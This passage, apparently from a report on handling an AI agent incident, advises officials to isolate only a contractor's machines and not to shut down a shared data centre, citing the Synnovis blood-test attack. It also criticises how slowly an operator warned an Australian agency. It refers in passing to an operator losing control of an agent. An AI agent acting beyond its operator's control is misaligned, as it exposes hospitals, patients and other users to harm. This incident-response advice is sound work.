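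The worst mistake would be to cut off services that patients need. The data centre near Slough might hold records for hospitals that the agent has not touched, so a minister who had the whole building turned off could harm their patients. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, and the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. Officials should therefore ask the data centre's operator who else uses the building and, if they can, isolate only the contractor's machines.

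Companies make mistakes too. For example, OpenAI's warning to the Australian agency arrived by email at 2.42 a.m., in an inbox that staff checked once a day, although the agency had a security team on duty around the clock. An operator that loses control of an agent should telephone the NCSC and any known victims without waiting to finish its own investigation.
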